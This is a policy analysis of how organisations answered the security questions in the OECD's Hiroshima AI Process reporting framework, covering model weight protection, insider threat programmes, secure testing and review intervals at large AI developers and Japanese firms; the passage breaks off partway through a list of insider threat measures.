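# Information security and model weight protection in the first Hiroshima AI Process reports

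## What does the questionnaire ask about security, and who answered it?

The Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) is a G7 initiative, begun in 2023 under Japan's presidency, that produced a voluntary code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI. In February 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) opened a reporting framework for the code, a questionnaire in which organisations publicly describe how they apply it. In one of its seven sections, on risk management and information security, the OECD asked organisations how they protect unreleased model weights and whether they have a programme for detecting insider threats. Twenty-five organisations published reports that year, including OpenAI, Google and a Korean preparatory school. A second version of the questionnaire followed in May 2026, and most of the organisations from the first round have since reported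 again.

### Weights, insiders and RAND's security levels

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. Whoever copies them can run the model without its developer. Security specialists call unauthorised copying exfiltration. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, singled out weights for protection because producing them takes everything that makes a model expensive: computing power, data and algorithmic work. Reported training costs at the time were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids these expenses and needs only some computing power and knowledge of the model's architecture, which an attacker may be able to infer from the weights. The developer's usage limits and monitoring no longer apply to the stolen copy. Protecting weights serves no purpose if the developer has already published them.

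An insider threat is theft, sabotage or leakage by someone with legitimate access, such as an employee or contractor. RAND's list of attack methods includes bribery, extortion and getting an accomplice hired. The experts it interviewed generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk, but they disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted to cut the number to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable.

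RAND defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attacker that a system at each level should be able to stop. Each level includes all the controls of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples of controls added at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs: hobbyist hackers and untargeted mass attacks | Access controls and logs, multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts | Weights stored only on servers, mandatory external security reviews |
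| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders, including disgruntled employees and industrial spies | Insider threat programme, approval by several people for sensitive access, interfaces that make weights hard to copy |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on the rate of output, occasional integrity tests of employees |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weight storage on a completely isolated network, eight independent security layers |

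RAND's threat models include insiders only from SL3 up, though RAND warns that they are one of the biggest risks for a system at SL2. An insider threat programme is therefore a sign that a company is aiming for SL3, though the company could still be well short of SL3 on everything else.

The scale is a rough measure. RAND offered its lists of controls as information for security teams and said they were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but much less about the top of the scale, where some thought the SL3 controls would stop any attacker and others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 unachievable for the time being. The scale is still in use. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out a first version of a standard for AI data centres that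 aim to reach SL5.

### From the code of conduct to the questionnaire

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* dates from 30 October 2023 and contains eleven actions. Action 6 is the security action. In it the G7 calls for investment in "robust security controls, including physical security, cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards" at every stage of an AI system's life. The detail under that heading comes to four demands:

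- Organisations should assess cybersecurity risks and adopt policies and technical solutions appropriate to them.
- They should store and work with model weights in "an appropriately secure environment with limited access", to reduce the risks of unsanctioned release and of unauthorised access.
- They should have a process for managing vulnerabilities and should review their security measures regularly.
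- They should set up "a robust insider threat detection program", in keeping with the protection they give their most valuable trade secrets. The G7's example is limiting access to proprietary and unreleased weights.

Action 1 adds that AI systems should be tested in secure environments. The G7 qualified all of this with a general instruction to act in proportion to the risks, and did not say which classes of attacker the controls should stop.

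The G7 also promised in the code to develop monitoring tools, and in March 2024 its ministers gave that job to the OECD. A pilot of the draft questionnaire ran from 9 July to 6 September 2024 with 20 organisations from 10 countries, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The participants included AI developers, research institutions and firms that sell AI auditing. G7 members saw the results on 18 September and agreed on the questionnaire by the end of the year. The OECD launched it on 7 February 2025.

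### The security questions in version 1

Version 1 of the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* has 39 questions, nearly all with an open text box. Only question 1(d), on the use of incident reports, has a formal yes/no field. Three of the eight questions in Section 2 concern security, namely 2(c), 2(g) and 2(h). The other five cover general risk management, testing, data quality, intellectual property and privacy.

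Question 2(c) reads: "When does testing take place in secure environments, if at all, and how?" The phrase "if at all" lets a filer answer that it never does. Other filers are asked to describe their testing, but the OECD did not define a secure environment.

Question 2(g) opens with a general request about AI-specific security practices, both "operational and cyber/physical", and then has five parts:

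- **(i) Cyber risk.** How does the organisation assess cybersecurity risks and put policies in place to improve the security of its advanced AI systems? This invites description.
- **(ii) Weights and trade secrets.** How does it protect its most valuable intellectual property, "for example by limiting access to proprietary and unreleased model weights"? A second sentence asks for the measures that keep weights, algorithms, servers and datasets in a secure environment with limited access. This also invites description, and it is the only place in the questionnaire where weights come up.
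- **(iii) Vulnerability management.** What is the process, and does the organisation act on the vulnerabilities it identifies, including together with others? The first half needs a description, while a bare yes would satisfy the second.
- **(iv) Frequency of review.** How often does the organisation review its security measures? An interval is enough.
- **(v) Insider threats.** "Does your organization have an insider threat detection program?" The wording calls for a yes or a no.

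Part (v) is much weaker than the G7 code it is based on. In the code, the G7 called for a "robust" programme and tied it to limits on who can access unreleased weights. The OECD moved the weights to part (ii), dropped "robust" and asked only whether a programme exists. A respondent can answer truthfully in one word without saying whom the programme covers or what it is meant to detect.

All five parts also share a single answer box, so a filer can write a general paragraph about security and skip insiders or weights without leaving a blank. Some filers still answered each part separately. For example, the *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) from ABEJA, a Japanese AI company, has five short answers numbered to match the parts.

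The OECD asked in question 2(h) how the organisation addresses "vulnerabilities, incidents, emerging risks and misuse", including after deployment. The question is open-ended and overlaps with 2(g)(iii), so organisations may describe vulnerability handling under either. The wording in the published reports differs slightly from that in the questionnaire document. In ABEJA's report, the heading of 2(h) ends after "emerging risks" and omits misuse and deployment.

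None of these questions asks what kind of attacker a filer's controls should withstand, which is the sole basis for RAND's levels. Readers can place a first-round answer on that scale only if the filer volunteered this information or named controls distinctive enough to suggest a level.

### The terms of publication

Reporting is voluntary, and the OECD publishes each report in full under the filer's name. In the disclaimer above its list of reports, the OECD states that it does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" what organisations submit. Filers are solely responsible for the accuracy of their reports and must leave out confidential, proprietary, personal or otherwise sensitive information. Listing a report does not mean that the OECD endorses the filer's practices or certifies that it complies with the code. At the end of the version 1 form, the filer ticks a box to confirm that its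 answers are accurate and truthful to the best of its knowledge.

In the questions and answers for its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, the OECD said it would confirm that a filer is based in an eligible jurisdiction, that every question has an answer and that the links work, but would not assess the substance of reports. It also reserved the right to request supporting information, which would stay private, and to delist an organisation that acts inconsistently with its report or goes more than a year without filing.

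The ban on confidential information affects 2(g)(ii) most. A detailed public account of how a company stores its weights would help someone planning to steal them, and RAND accepts that security teams hold information they cannot responsibly share. An answer with little detail may therefore reflect weak controls or ordinary discretion, and someone who reads only the report cannot tell which.

### The 25 first-round filers

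The table groups the filers by type and lists the 2025 date the OECD gives for each report. The OECD calls these publication dates, but most are earlier than the first public release in late April and are probably submission dates.

| Type | Filers |
|---|---|
| Largest AI developers | Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI (US, 15 April); Google (US, 18 April); Amazon (US, 31 October) |
| Smaller model developers | AI21 Labs (Israel, 20 March); Preferred Networks (Japan, 11 April); ABEJA (Japan, 18 November) |
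| Telecoms groups | NTT (Japan, 11 April); TELUS (Canada, 11 April); SoftBank (Japan, 16 April); KDDI (Japan, 18 April); TELUS Digital (Canada, 28 May) |
| Enterprise technology and online services | NEC (Japan, 15 April); Salesforce (US, 15 April); Fujitsu (Japan, 22 April); Rakuten (Japan, 23 April); Hitachi (Japan, 13 November); Infosys (India, 29 December) |
| Small and specialist organisations | MGOIT (Romania, 15 February); West Lake research & education service, part of Palo Alto Research (US, 17 March); Data Privacy and AI (Germany, 5 April); Fayston Preparatory School (Korea, 5 April); KYP.ai (Germany, 14 April); Milestone (Denmark, 15 October) |

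The G7 wrote its code for developers of "the most advanced AI systems", but many of the organisations on this list are not such developers. Part (ii) of 2(g) is written for organisations with proprietary weights to protect, and several of the 25 may not have any. The big American developers did take part, though. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* lists thirteen companies that had committed to take part at the launch, and twelve of them were in the first release. The thirteenth, Amazon, missed the April deadline by six months.

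Published counts of the filers vary, mostly because organisations kept filing reports. The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency*, which announced the first release, counts 19 organisations. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group, dates that release to 22 April in its *Hiroshima AI Process* but counts 17, leaving out MGOIT and West Lake. TELUS Digital filed in May, bringing the total to 20. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications gives the same total for June 2025 in *広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き* (2026), a guide for prospective filers. That total also fits the OECD's September analysis, *How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025). The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* page now describes that analysis as covering 25 reports, which cannot be right because Milestone, Amazon, Hitachi, ABEJA and Infosys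 all filed after it came out.

Those five bring the total to 25 by the end of December. *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, a Brookings study by Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), gives a count of 24, which probably leaves out Infosys, which filed two days before the end of the year.

### What changed in version 2.0

The OECD launched version 2.0 on 28 May 2026 and presented it as a simpler form meant to attract smaller firms (OECD, 2026). Each organisation now starts by ticking its role (model developer, application developer or deployer), and each question lists the roles it is meant for. This should help with the problem of organisations that have no weights of their own. The form still has seven sections, but many questions now pair tick-boxes with free text, so that readers can count how many organisations report a practice and see how they carry it out, as the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*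 explains.

The change is clearest in the questions on secure testing. The old question 2(c) was a single sentence. Question 8 of the OECD's *HIROSHIMA AI PROCESS VOLUNTARY REPORTING FRAMEWORK V2.0* replaces it with fifteen measures to tick, including network isolation, limits on outbound internet access, role-based permissions and audit logs, and a follow-up question about which team oversees secure testing. The list draws more detail from filers than the old question's "if at all, and how?" did, but a tick does not show whether a measure covers every test or only one. A filer can also skip the list and describe its approach in general terms under "other".

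Question 11, which replaces 2(g), covers how the organisation assesses cybersecurity risks and adopts policies to improve the security of its advanced AI systems. It repeats the old part (i) almost word for word, adding the system's lifecycle. Neither that wording nor questions 1 to 10 mention model weights or insider threats, and question 9, on intellectual property, is now almost entirely about copyright in training data and outputs. The only place left in the security section for weights and insiders is the four tick-box groups under question 11 (11.A to 11.D), the first of which covers governance, policy and assessments. Here too the filer may describe its overall approach under "Other" instead of ticking boxes, so a 2026 report can still omit either subject.

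Several questions now cover the subject of 2(h). Filers state whether they receive and share reports of vulnerabilities and incidents (question 3), what rewards they offer for disclosure, such as bug bounties (question 4), and how they manage risks and vulnerabilities at each stage of the lifecycle (question 7).

The OECD received 31 reports under the new version between June and September 2026. By late November, 16 of the 25 first-round filers had reported again. Five of the nine that had not (ABEJA, Amazon, KYP.ai, Preferred Networks and SoftBank) were on the OECD's May list of organisations that had pledged to file. The other four were AI21 Labs, Milestone, TELUS Digital and West Lake.

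## What did the largest AI developers say about protecting weights and watching for insiders?

Three of the five largest developers, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, wrote out answers to the security questions in 2025, and each reported a dedicated insider threat team. Anthropic and Amazon mostly referred readers to other company documents. Only OpenAI and Microsoft used their answers to question 2(g) to describe how they protect model weights.

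| Question (2025 reports) | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic | Microsoft | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2(c) Secure testing | Answered | Answered | Reference only | Answered | Two sentences and a reference |
| 2(g)(i) Cyber risk | Answered | Work with partners only | Reference only | Answered | Reference only |
| 2(g)(ii) Weights and trade secrets | Answered | Answered without mentioning weights | Reference only | Answered | Reference only |
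| 2(g)(iii) Vulnerability management | Answered | One sentence on bug rewards | Reference only | Answered | Reference only |
| 2(g)(iv) Frequency of review | Continuous, with an audit at least yearly | No interval | Reference only | At least yearly | Reference only |
| 2(g)(v) Insider threats | Dedicated team | Dedicated team | Reference only | Dedicated team | Reference only |

All of these developers except Amazon have since filed again under version 2.0. The OECD dates the four new reports 2 October 2026 and still lists the 2025 reports.

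### OpenAI

OpenAI wrote that it treats unreleased weights as "core intellectual property", gives access only to people whose roles require it, and handles weights only inside secured infrastructure. The technical controls it listed for that infrastructure are physical security at data centres, cryptographic protections, real-time monitoring, layered network defences, and supply chain controls. It did not say how many people have access, who approves access, or whether one approved person acting alone could copy the weights.

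Restricting access by role keeps out employees who don't need the weights, but it still admits researchers who do. OpenAI relies on its insider threat programme to address the risk from those researchers. A dedicated team handles prevention, detection and response by enforcing policies, educating staff, controlling access, monitoring for anomalous or high-risk activity, and conducting investigations. This is considerably more than part (v) required. OpenAI did not say whether the programme also covers contractors.

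The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board oversees the insider programme along with cybersecurity and physical security. OpenAI described its practices as "aligned with" four outside frameworks:

- ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security.
- SOC 2, a type of audit report on a service company's controls.
- NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls.
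- FedRAMP, the US programme for approving cloud services for federal use.

A company can align its practices with a standard without being certified. But OpenAI mentioned gathering evidence for ISO 27001 and SOC 2 in its Section 4 answer on incident records, which suggests that someone assesses the company against those two standards.

OpenAI also cited six infrastructure measures from its 2024 post, *Reimagining Secure Infrastructure for Advanced AI*. They are trusted computing for AI accelerators (using security features built into the chips that run models), isolation of networks and tenants, innovation in data centre security, audit and compliance programmes specific to AI, AI for cyber defence, and a combined item on resilience, redundancy and research.

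OpenAI says it applies the controls in the paragraph on weights, but it is unclear from its answer whether it has all six measures in place. OpenAI wrote that it had "published" the measures, which is a weaker claim than having adopted them, and the post's title sounds more like a set of proposals than an inventory. However, OpenAI referred readers to the same post for more technical detail on controls it says it uses. It also reported under question 2(a) that it monitors for threats with AI-powered defences, so at least the fifth measure seems to be in operation.

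OpenAI said that it continuously assesses its systems for cyber risk and adapts its controls as models become more capable. Its vulnerability management combines continuous scanning, threat intelligence, bug bounties, outside audits and red teaming, in which specialists simulate attacks. SpecterOps, an outside partner, runs these simulated attacks on OpenAI's corporate, cloud and production environments. The only definite review interval OpenAI gave was for an independent audit, at least once a year, of its security measures and vulnerability management process.

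OpenAI answered yes to question 2(c), but only for "certain types of testing". It uses secure environments particularly for models it has not yet shown to a wider audience, tests with sensitive data, and red team exercises that might cause leaks. Only approved users can enter these environments, and OpenAI logs and monitors activity in them.

### Google

Google numbered its answers to match the five parts of 2(g). Under (ii), which covers weights, it wrote that it develops, trains and stores its frontier models within its own infrastructure, with support from central security teams. It said it was the first to introduce zero-trust architecture, in which a system checks every request for access, including those from inside the company's network. It also listed round-the-clock monitoring of its products, services and infrastructure, and several red teams. Google never mentioned weights in the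 answer, and it did not say who may access them.

Google's monitoring presumably covers the weights, since Google keeps its models on the infrastructure it monitors. But the question was about limits on access, and a reader cannot tell from Google's answer even roughly how many people can access an unreleased model.

Google addressed the subject more directly in two other places. Under 2(a), it cited its Frontier Safety Framework, a set of protocols for severe risks from powerful models, and wrote that for misuse risks it has "security mitigations intended to prevent the exfiltration of model weights", but it did not list them. In its introduction to 2(g), it named "model exfiltration" among the risks it addresses through its Secure AI Framework (SAIF), the company's scheme for securing AI systems. It then described filtering of inputs and outputs against prompt injection (hidden instructions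 that hijack a model), and data sanitisation and access controls against data poisoning (tampering with training data), but gave no example for exfiltration.

Secrecy may explain some of this, but probably not all of it. Google (2025) is a copy of the same report that preserves its links. In Section 1, the sentence about round-the-clock monitoring links to a public policy page by Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, at a heading on security controls "including securing model weights". So Google had already published something under that heading and could have cited it in answer to (ii).

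The other parts are uneven:

- **(i) Cyber risk.** Google described sharing threat intelligence, contributing to research and providing tools for developers. It did not explain how it assesses risks to its own AI systems.
- **(iii) Vulnerability management.** The whole answer is that Google maintains a Vulnerability Reward Program. Elsewhere in the report it explained that the programme has run since November 2010 and that a recent update clarified how it applies to AI products. It did not describe how it ranks or fixes the flaws that people report.
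- **(iv) Frequency of review.** Google's security teams review plans for its networks and services and carry out "routine" evaluations and audits, sometimes with outside experts. It gave no interval.
- **(v) Insider threats.** Google answered yes and cited "a dedicated team for insider threat and abuse". The rest of the answer is about incident response and bug rewards, so the report contains nothing on how the team detects insiders.

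In its answer to question 2(c), Google wrote that testing takes place in "appropriately secured environments" on its own infrastructure, where it can apply its Secure AI Framework (SAIF). It added that trusted external testers also receive secure access. It did not describe specific controls on those environments.

### Anthropic

Anthropic gave no security details in its answers to 2(c) and 2(g). It referred readers instead to its Transparency Hub, the web page where it describes how it meets its voluntary commitments. It cited the section "Security During External Testing" for 2(c), and "Cybersecurity and Insider Threat Safeguards" and "Risk Assessment and Mitigation" for all five parts of 2(g). The only related practice it described in the report itself, under question 4(b), is security and privacy training for all staff when they join and every year after that.

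What Anthropic told the OECD therefore depends on what the hub contained at the time. An archived copy, Anthropic (2024), is dated 19 November 2024 but mentions the Anthropic Economic Index, which the company launched in February 2025, so Anthropic must have edited the page after the stated date. The copy is probably close to what a reader would have found in April 2025.

In that copy, the section on cybersecurity and insider threats has six items. Anthropic wrote that it:

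- has security controls tailored to AI development;
- engages independent assessors, and makes the resulting documents available on its Trust Center, a separate site;
- regularly reviews its threat model, taking account of the methods of "significant threat actors, including nation-states";
- studies how to make models resist prompt injection and jailbreaks;
- inspects its supply chain;
- offers security features such as audit logs to business customers.

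None of the six mentions weights or is about insiders, so part (v) of 2(g) went unanswered apart from the words "Insider Threat" in a section title.

The other section cited for 2(g) fills some of the gaps. For part (iii), Anthropic had a public policy for disclosing vulnerabilities and two private bug bounty programmes, one for model safety and one for security flaws. For part (iv), it reviewed its threat model "regularly" and took part in outside evaluations "periodically", without giving an interval for either. The section also covers its Responsible Scaling Policy, under which it adds security safeguards when a model reaches certain capability thresholds. Anthropic stated that models beyond those thresholds would present "intolerable levels of risk" if it stored them under its current safeguards. This statement is unusually frank about the limits of a company's own security, and is the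 closest the two sections come to answering the question about weights.

The most concrete measure is the use of "two-party controls", which Anthropic said protect its models, along with validation of each user's access and multifactor authentication, in the section it cited for 2(c). Under a two-party control, one person normally cannot complete a sensitive action without a second person's approval, which directly defends against a lone insider. RAND includes approval by several people among its SL3 controls. Anthropic did not specify which actions need a second person, and a reader who followed only the references under 2(g) would have missed the control. In the section cited for 2(c), Anthropic also wrote that it runs internal evaluations on its own infrastructure, while external evaluators use the model through an interface with settings that prevent the storage of content.

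Anthropic has since changed the hub, though its 2025 OECD report still refers to the old section names. By 28 August 2025, four months after the filing, Anthropic (2025) had replaced "significant threat actors, including nation-states" with "sophisticated threat actors". The new phrase may well include states, but the old one was the section's only reference to a specific type of attacker. Anthropic had also replaced the sentence about intolerable risk with a more neutral explanation that the thresholds correspond to different levels of required security.

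Anthropic (2026) updated the hub again on 23 July 2026. The section on cybersecurity and insider threats is now called "Cybersecurity Safeguards" and has eight items, still with nothing about insiders. The first two cover a scheme that gives vetted security professionals wider access to some models and a tool that scans code for flaws, both of which help others with security. The supply chain item is more detailed. Vendors that hold Anthropic's data or infrastructure must now maintain a documented security programme, undergo independent audits and hold recognised certifications. The statement on two-party controls is unchanged.

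The hub now refers to Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which it did not do in 2025. Anthropic published the framework in December 2025, partly to comply with SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, and wrote that it covers how the company protects model weights. The hub does not list those protections, so a reader starting from the 2025 OECD report would have to follow one reference to the hub and another to the framework to find them.

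### Microsoft

Microsoft used each part of 2(g) as a heading and answered under it. Its report is the most detailed of the five on both protecting weights and watching for insiders.

It encrypts weights at rest (in storage) and in transit (moving across a network), citing the risk of model theft. A thief who copies the stored file cannot use it without the key. This encryption alone does not protect weights while a model is running, because the computer normally has to decrypt them first. Microsoft wrote that it applies stricter controls to highly capable models but did not name them.

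Microsoft also separates the systems it uses to develop software from those it uses to run it, gives each person the least access their job requires, and uses just-in-time access, so people receive permission when they need it instead of holding it permanently. It monitors its AI environments for internal and external threats. At data centres, staff with an approved business need get time-limited entry through successive perimeters, and Microsoft analyses its access records for anomalies. A separate assurance programme covers suppliers.

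In answer to part (v), Microsoft said its Digital Security and Resilience Insider Threat Team is responsible for detecting and preventing insider threats. When designing defences, its engineers assume insider threats as they work out how someone might attack a system. All its red team operations also "assume insider access", so the simulated attacker starts with the kind of access an insider might have and tests how much further they could get. Microsoft said it restricts privileged access because of these operations.

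Microsoft's answer on cyber risk centres on the Security Development Lifecycle, its security policy for building software, to which it has added requirements specific to AI. In November 2023 it also began the Secure Future Initiative, a multiyear programme to improve security across the company. Outside assessors examine its products against ISO 27001, SOC 2 and other standards. Microsoft reported having more than 10,000 people in its threat intelligence community and tracking over 300 attacker groups in 2023, including 160 linked to states. These figures do not measure how many of those groups its protection for weights could stop.

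Microsoft follows two international standards on vulnerabilities, ISO/IEC 29147 for disclosing them and ISO/IEC 30111 for handling them. Under 2(h), it explained that when someone outside the company reports a serious enough flaw, the responsible product team fixes it and the Microsoft Security Response Center then verifies the fix. Microsoft also shares information on threats and vulnerabilities with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

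Microsoft gave the most definite answer of the five on how often it reviews security. It reviews its security standards at least once a year. It typically reviews individual systems during initial design, before releases or major updates, and at least annually.

For 2(c), Microsoft wrote that its product teams use secure testing platforms. Its AI Red Team, a central group of specialists, creates a secure virtual machine (a software-based computer isolated from other systems) "whenever possible". The team keeps test results in an environment where every operation requires a separate access request. External evaluators need credentials to query a model.

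### Amazon

Amazon focused its October 2025 report on its Nova family of models. It answered 2(g) in two sentences. It first said that its AI security is built on company-wide controls and the capabilities of AWS, its cloud business. It then referred readers to two parts of its Frontier Model Safety Framework, a company policy on severe risks: a section on safety and security measures for models with critical capabilities, and an appendix on "Foundational Security Practices".

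Amazon did not answer any of the five parts in the report itself. It did not mention limits on access to weights, an interval for reviewing security or an insider threat programme. In Section 2, it mentioned weights only to explain how it adjusts them during training.

Amazon gave some relevant information under question 1(e), where it described a bug bounty programme, coordinated disclosure of vulnerabilities, and a threat intelligence team that tracks dozens of advanced attacker groups. This would have partly answered parts (i) and (iii).

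In answer to 2(c), Amazon wrote that it tests its frontier models in "secure compute environments" and controls access to them through "a comprehensive security framework", and cited the same appendix for details. The substance of the answer is therefore in a company document that Amazon can revise without filing a new report, as Anthropic can with its hub. The October 2025 answers are still Amazon's latest.

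## What did the telecoms, enterprise and small filers say?

All nine Japanese companies that filed reports in 2025 answered question 2(g), but none mentioned model weights in their answers. Most described how they classify and protect confidential information in general. Eight gave an interval for reviewing security, usually a year. Only NTT and SoftBank said outright that they have an insider threat programme, each in one sentence.

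The nine filers are three telecoms groups (NTT (2025), KDDI and SoftBank), three technology companies (NEC, Fujitsu and Hitachi), the online services company Rakuten, and two smaller model developers (Preferred Networks and ABEJA). The comparison below uses only their 2025 reports, although six have filed again since.

It leaves out the 11 filers outside the largest five: AI21 Labs, Salesforce, TELUS, TELUS Digital, Infosys, Milestone, KYP.ai, MGOIT, Data Privacy and AI, Fayston Preparatory School and West Lake. That group includes all the very small and educational filers and most of the service companies, and their answers may be quite different.

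| Filer | Models of its own | Protection of valuable information | Frequency of review | Insider threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABEJA | Yes, published openly | Access according to importance, secure cloud servers | At least yearly | Internal rules against them |
| Preferred Networks | Yes | Measures "as necessary" after product testing | Policies yearly | Monitoring of logs and permissions |
| Rakuten | Yes, some published openly | No direct answer | At least yearly | Cloud monitoring, whistleblowing hotline |
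| SoftBank | Yes, some published openly | Minimal access; multifactor authentication and encryption "as needed" | "Regularly" | "We have one." |
| KDDI | Through a subsidiary | Classification, ISO/IEC 27001 certification | At least yearly | General security monitoring |
| NEC | Yes | Strict management by business owners, leak monitoring | Twice a year | Detection system with alerts |
| Fujitsu | Probably | Classification, access control, encryption, shared secure platform | At least yearly | Monitoring of privileged use |
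| NTT | Unclear | Access limits on trained models and datasets | At least yearly | Programme claimed, no details |
| Hitachi | No large language model | Classification, checks on systems before use | At least yearly | Filtering, logs, whistleblowing |

### Companies with models of their own

ABEJA, Preferred Networks, Rakuten and SoftBank develop language models, as does KDDI's subsidiary ELYZA. NEC has a division for developing AI models. Fujitsu records what data it uses to train AI systems, so it probably holds model weights too.

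ABEJA puts its language model in a public repository, and Rakuten has released its Rakuten AI 2.0 models to the open-source community. Neither company argued that the question hardly applied to it for that reason. Weights still need protection until they are released, as do those of any model a company keeps private. ABEJA wrote that it controls access according to the importance of each information asset and stores data on "highly secure cloud servers". Rakuten skipped the subject, going straight from cyber risk to vulnerability management, with only a general reference to "appropriate access control" before that. It wrote "N/A" under several other questions in its report, but not under this one.

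Preferred Networks developed and sells a foundation model called PLaMo and designs its own AI chips, so it clearly has something to protect. But in answer to part (ii) it wrote only that it adds security measures "as necessary" after testing each product, because products differ in how they are built. It seems to have read the question as one about product security. Testing a finished product can reveal how a customer or hacker might break in, but it does not determine who inside the company can copy an unreleased version of PLaMo.

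SoftBank described standard controls for "highly confidential information". It keeps access permissions to a minimum and uses multifactor authentication and encryption as needed. Under question 6(a), on safety research, it also mentioned work on fingerprinting, a way to show that it owns a model. This could help SoftBank prove that someone else is running a stolen copy, but it would not prevent the theft.

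Fujitsu came closest to describing the secure environment that the OECD asked about. It classifies confidential information by importance and by who may see it, and uses the classification to decide where to store the information, how to control access to it and how to encrypt it. Its developers build information systems, including AI systems, on the group-wide Fujitsu Developers Platform, which has stronger authentication, access control and monitoring. If Fujitsu's researchers also train models on this platform, these controls would cover the weights during development.

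At NEC, each business owner decides which information is important and manages it strictly. NEC does this under the Three Lines Model, a common scheme that divides responsibility for risk among business units, the staff who oversee them and internal auditors. NEC also monitors the channels through which information could leak.

KDDI also classifies its information assets and sets rules for handling each class. Of the nine, only KDDI said in its answer to 2(g) that it holds ISO/IEC 27001 certification. The others that cited standards used looser wording. For example, ABEJA assesses risks "based on standards such as ISO", and Fujitsu wrote its internal standards with reference to the ISO/IEC 27000 series and the US NIST Cybersecurity Framework. KDDI did not say whether its certification covers ELYZA, the subsidiary that develops the models. It named ELYZA in its answers on data quality and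 copyright but not in its answer on security.

Classifying information is a sensible way to run security in a large company, and all of these companies may well put model weights in the top class. None of them confirmed this in its report, though one sentence would have been enough.

### Companies that build on other companies' models

Hitachi wrote that it does not develop or provide its own large language models, but it still answered part (ii) in some detail. Its Confidential Information Management System sets rules for information at each level of confidentiality, from acquisition to disposal. Before staff use a system or cloud service, including an AI service, for confidential information, Hitachi assesses the service's protective measures and allows only data suited to that level of protection.

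A company that relies on someone else's model has to worry mainly about the confidential data it sends to that model, and Hitachi's rule addresses this risk rather than the theft of weights. Weight security may still be somewhat relevant to Hitachi, because its report also mentioned data "used for customer-specific tuning", and tuning normally produces new or altered weights. Hitachi did not say who holds them.

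Of the nine filers, NTT came closest to answering "not applicable". It wrote that its systems combine existing foundation models with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software looks up relevant documents and passes them to the model. It said it did not currently train or fine-tune these models further, so it would discuss the related security concerns if they became relevant. Yet in the next sentence it wrote that it manages versions of "trained models and datasets" and restricts access to them.

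Other parts of NTT's report make this harder to interpret. NTT described how it filters data for "the LLMs we provide", and said it was doing research to develop lightweight models that perform well in Japanese. One possible explanation is that the security answer covers only the systems NTT builds for customers, while a separate research unit trains models. If so, the answer leaves out the models whose weights NTT most needs to protect.

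Rakuten uses external models alongside its own. In its answer to question 2(a), it said it adopts only external models that meet its security requirements, but it did not list those requirements.

### Test environments and vulnerabilities

NEC gave the most specific answer to question 2(c), on secure testing. Before offering a service, it evaluates the system in an environment that blocks outside networks and requires users to authenticate. Both measures would make it harder to copy a model during testing.

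Preferred Networks, KDDI, Rakuten and Hitachi emphasised that they test models separately from the live service. This keeps a faulty model from disrupting customers, but does not by itself stop anyone from copying it. SoftBank builds secure test environments to an internal standard and mostly uses dummy data in them, which limits what a leak could expose. Fujitsu gives customers a dedicated environment on its Kozuchi platform, where they can check models for fairness using their own data. ABEJA and NTT described some of their testing but did not say whether the environment was secure.

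The companies gave fuller answers on vulnerabilities. Fujitsu keeps a database of its IT assets, including AI systems, checks it against incoming vulnerability reports, and tracks each fix with a ticket. Hitachi keeps a similar register of the software in its systems, so it can tell which systems a newly published flaw affects. Rakuten uses a single database to record flaws found by its own testing or reported by outsiders, and works with JPCERT/CC, Japan's coordination centre for computer emergencies.

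Rakuten was also the most specific about attacks on AI. It named data poisoning and prompt injection, and said it assesses risks using the OWASP list of the ten main risks for language model applications and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of methods for attacking AI systems.

NTT reported that it monitors its RAG systems and responds after incidents, but acknowledged that it had not yet decided whether it needed regular checks to find problems in advance.

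Rewards for outsiders who report flaws are much rarer in this group than among the largest developers, four of which reported bug bounties. Preferred Networks, NEC, Hitachi, ABEJA, KDDI and SoftBank said they had no incentive programme. NTT had not introduced one for its large consumer services. Rakuten has run a vulnerability disclosure programme since 2023 but did not say whether it pays for reports.

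### Review intervals

The answers to part (iv) were the most uniform, probably because it requires only a single fact. NTT, KDDI, Fujitsu, Hitachi, Rakuten and ABEJA all review their security measures at least once a year. Most also carry out extra reviews in response to events such as incidents or urgent vulnerabilities. Preferred Networks had scheduled yearly reviews of its policies, followed by reviews of how it implements them.

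NEC reviews its security measures twice a year at an Information Security Strategy Meeting and scans servers exposed to the internet for vulnerabilities every quarter. It runs penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into a system, when it sets up an environment and afterwards only when necessary. SoftBank was the only one of the nine filers that didn't say how often it reviews its security measures.

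Apart from NEC, the companies gave little indication of whether a yearly review meant a thorough test of every control or a meeting to reapprove a policy.

### Insider threats

The two companies that answered part (v) with a plain yes gave the least information. SoftBank's entire answer was "We have one." NTT wrote that it has a detection programme to guard against internal security risks but did not say whom it monitors or how.

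Five others described methods without claiming to have a programme:

- **NEC** has a system that detects risky behaviour and issues an alert if critical information leaks or someone acts unusually. It gave the same description under part (ii), so this system is also one of its main protections for trade secrets.
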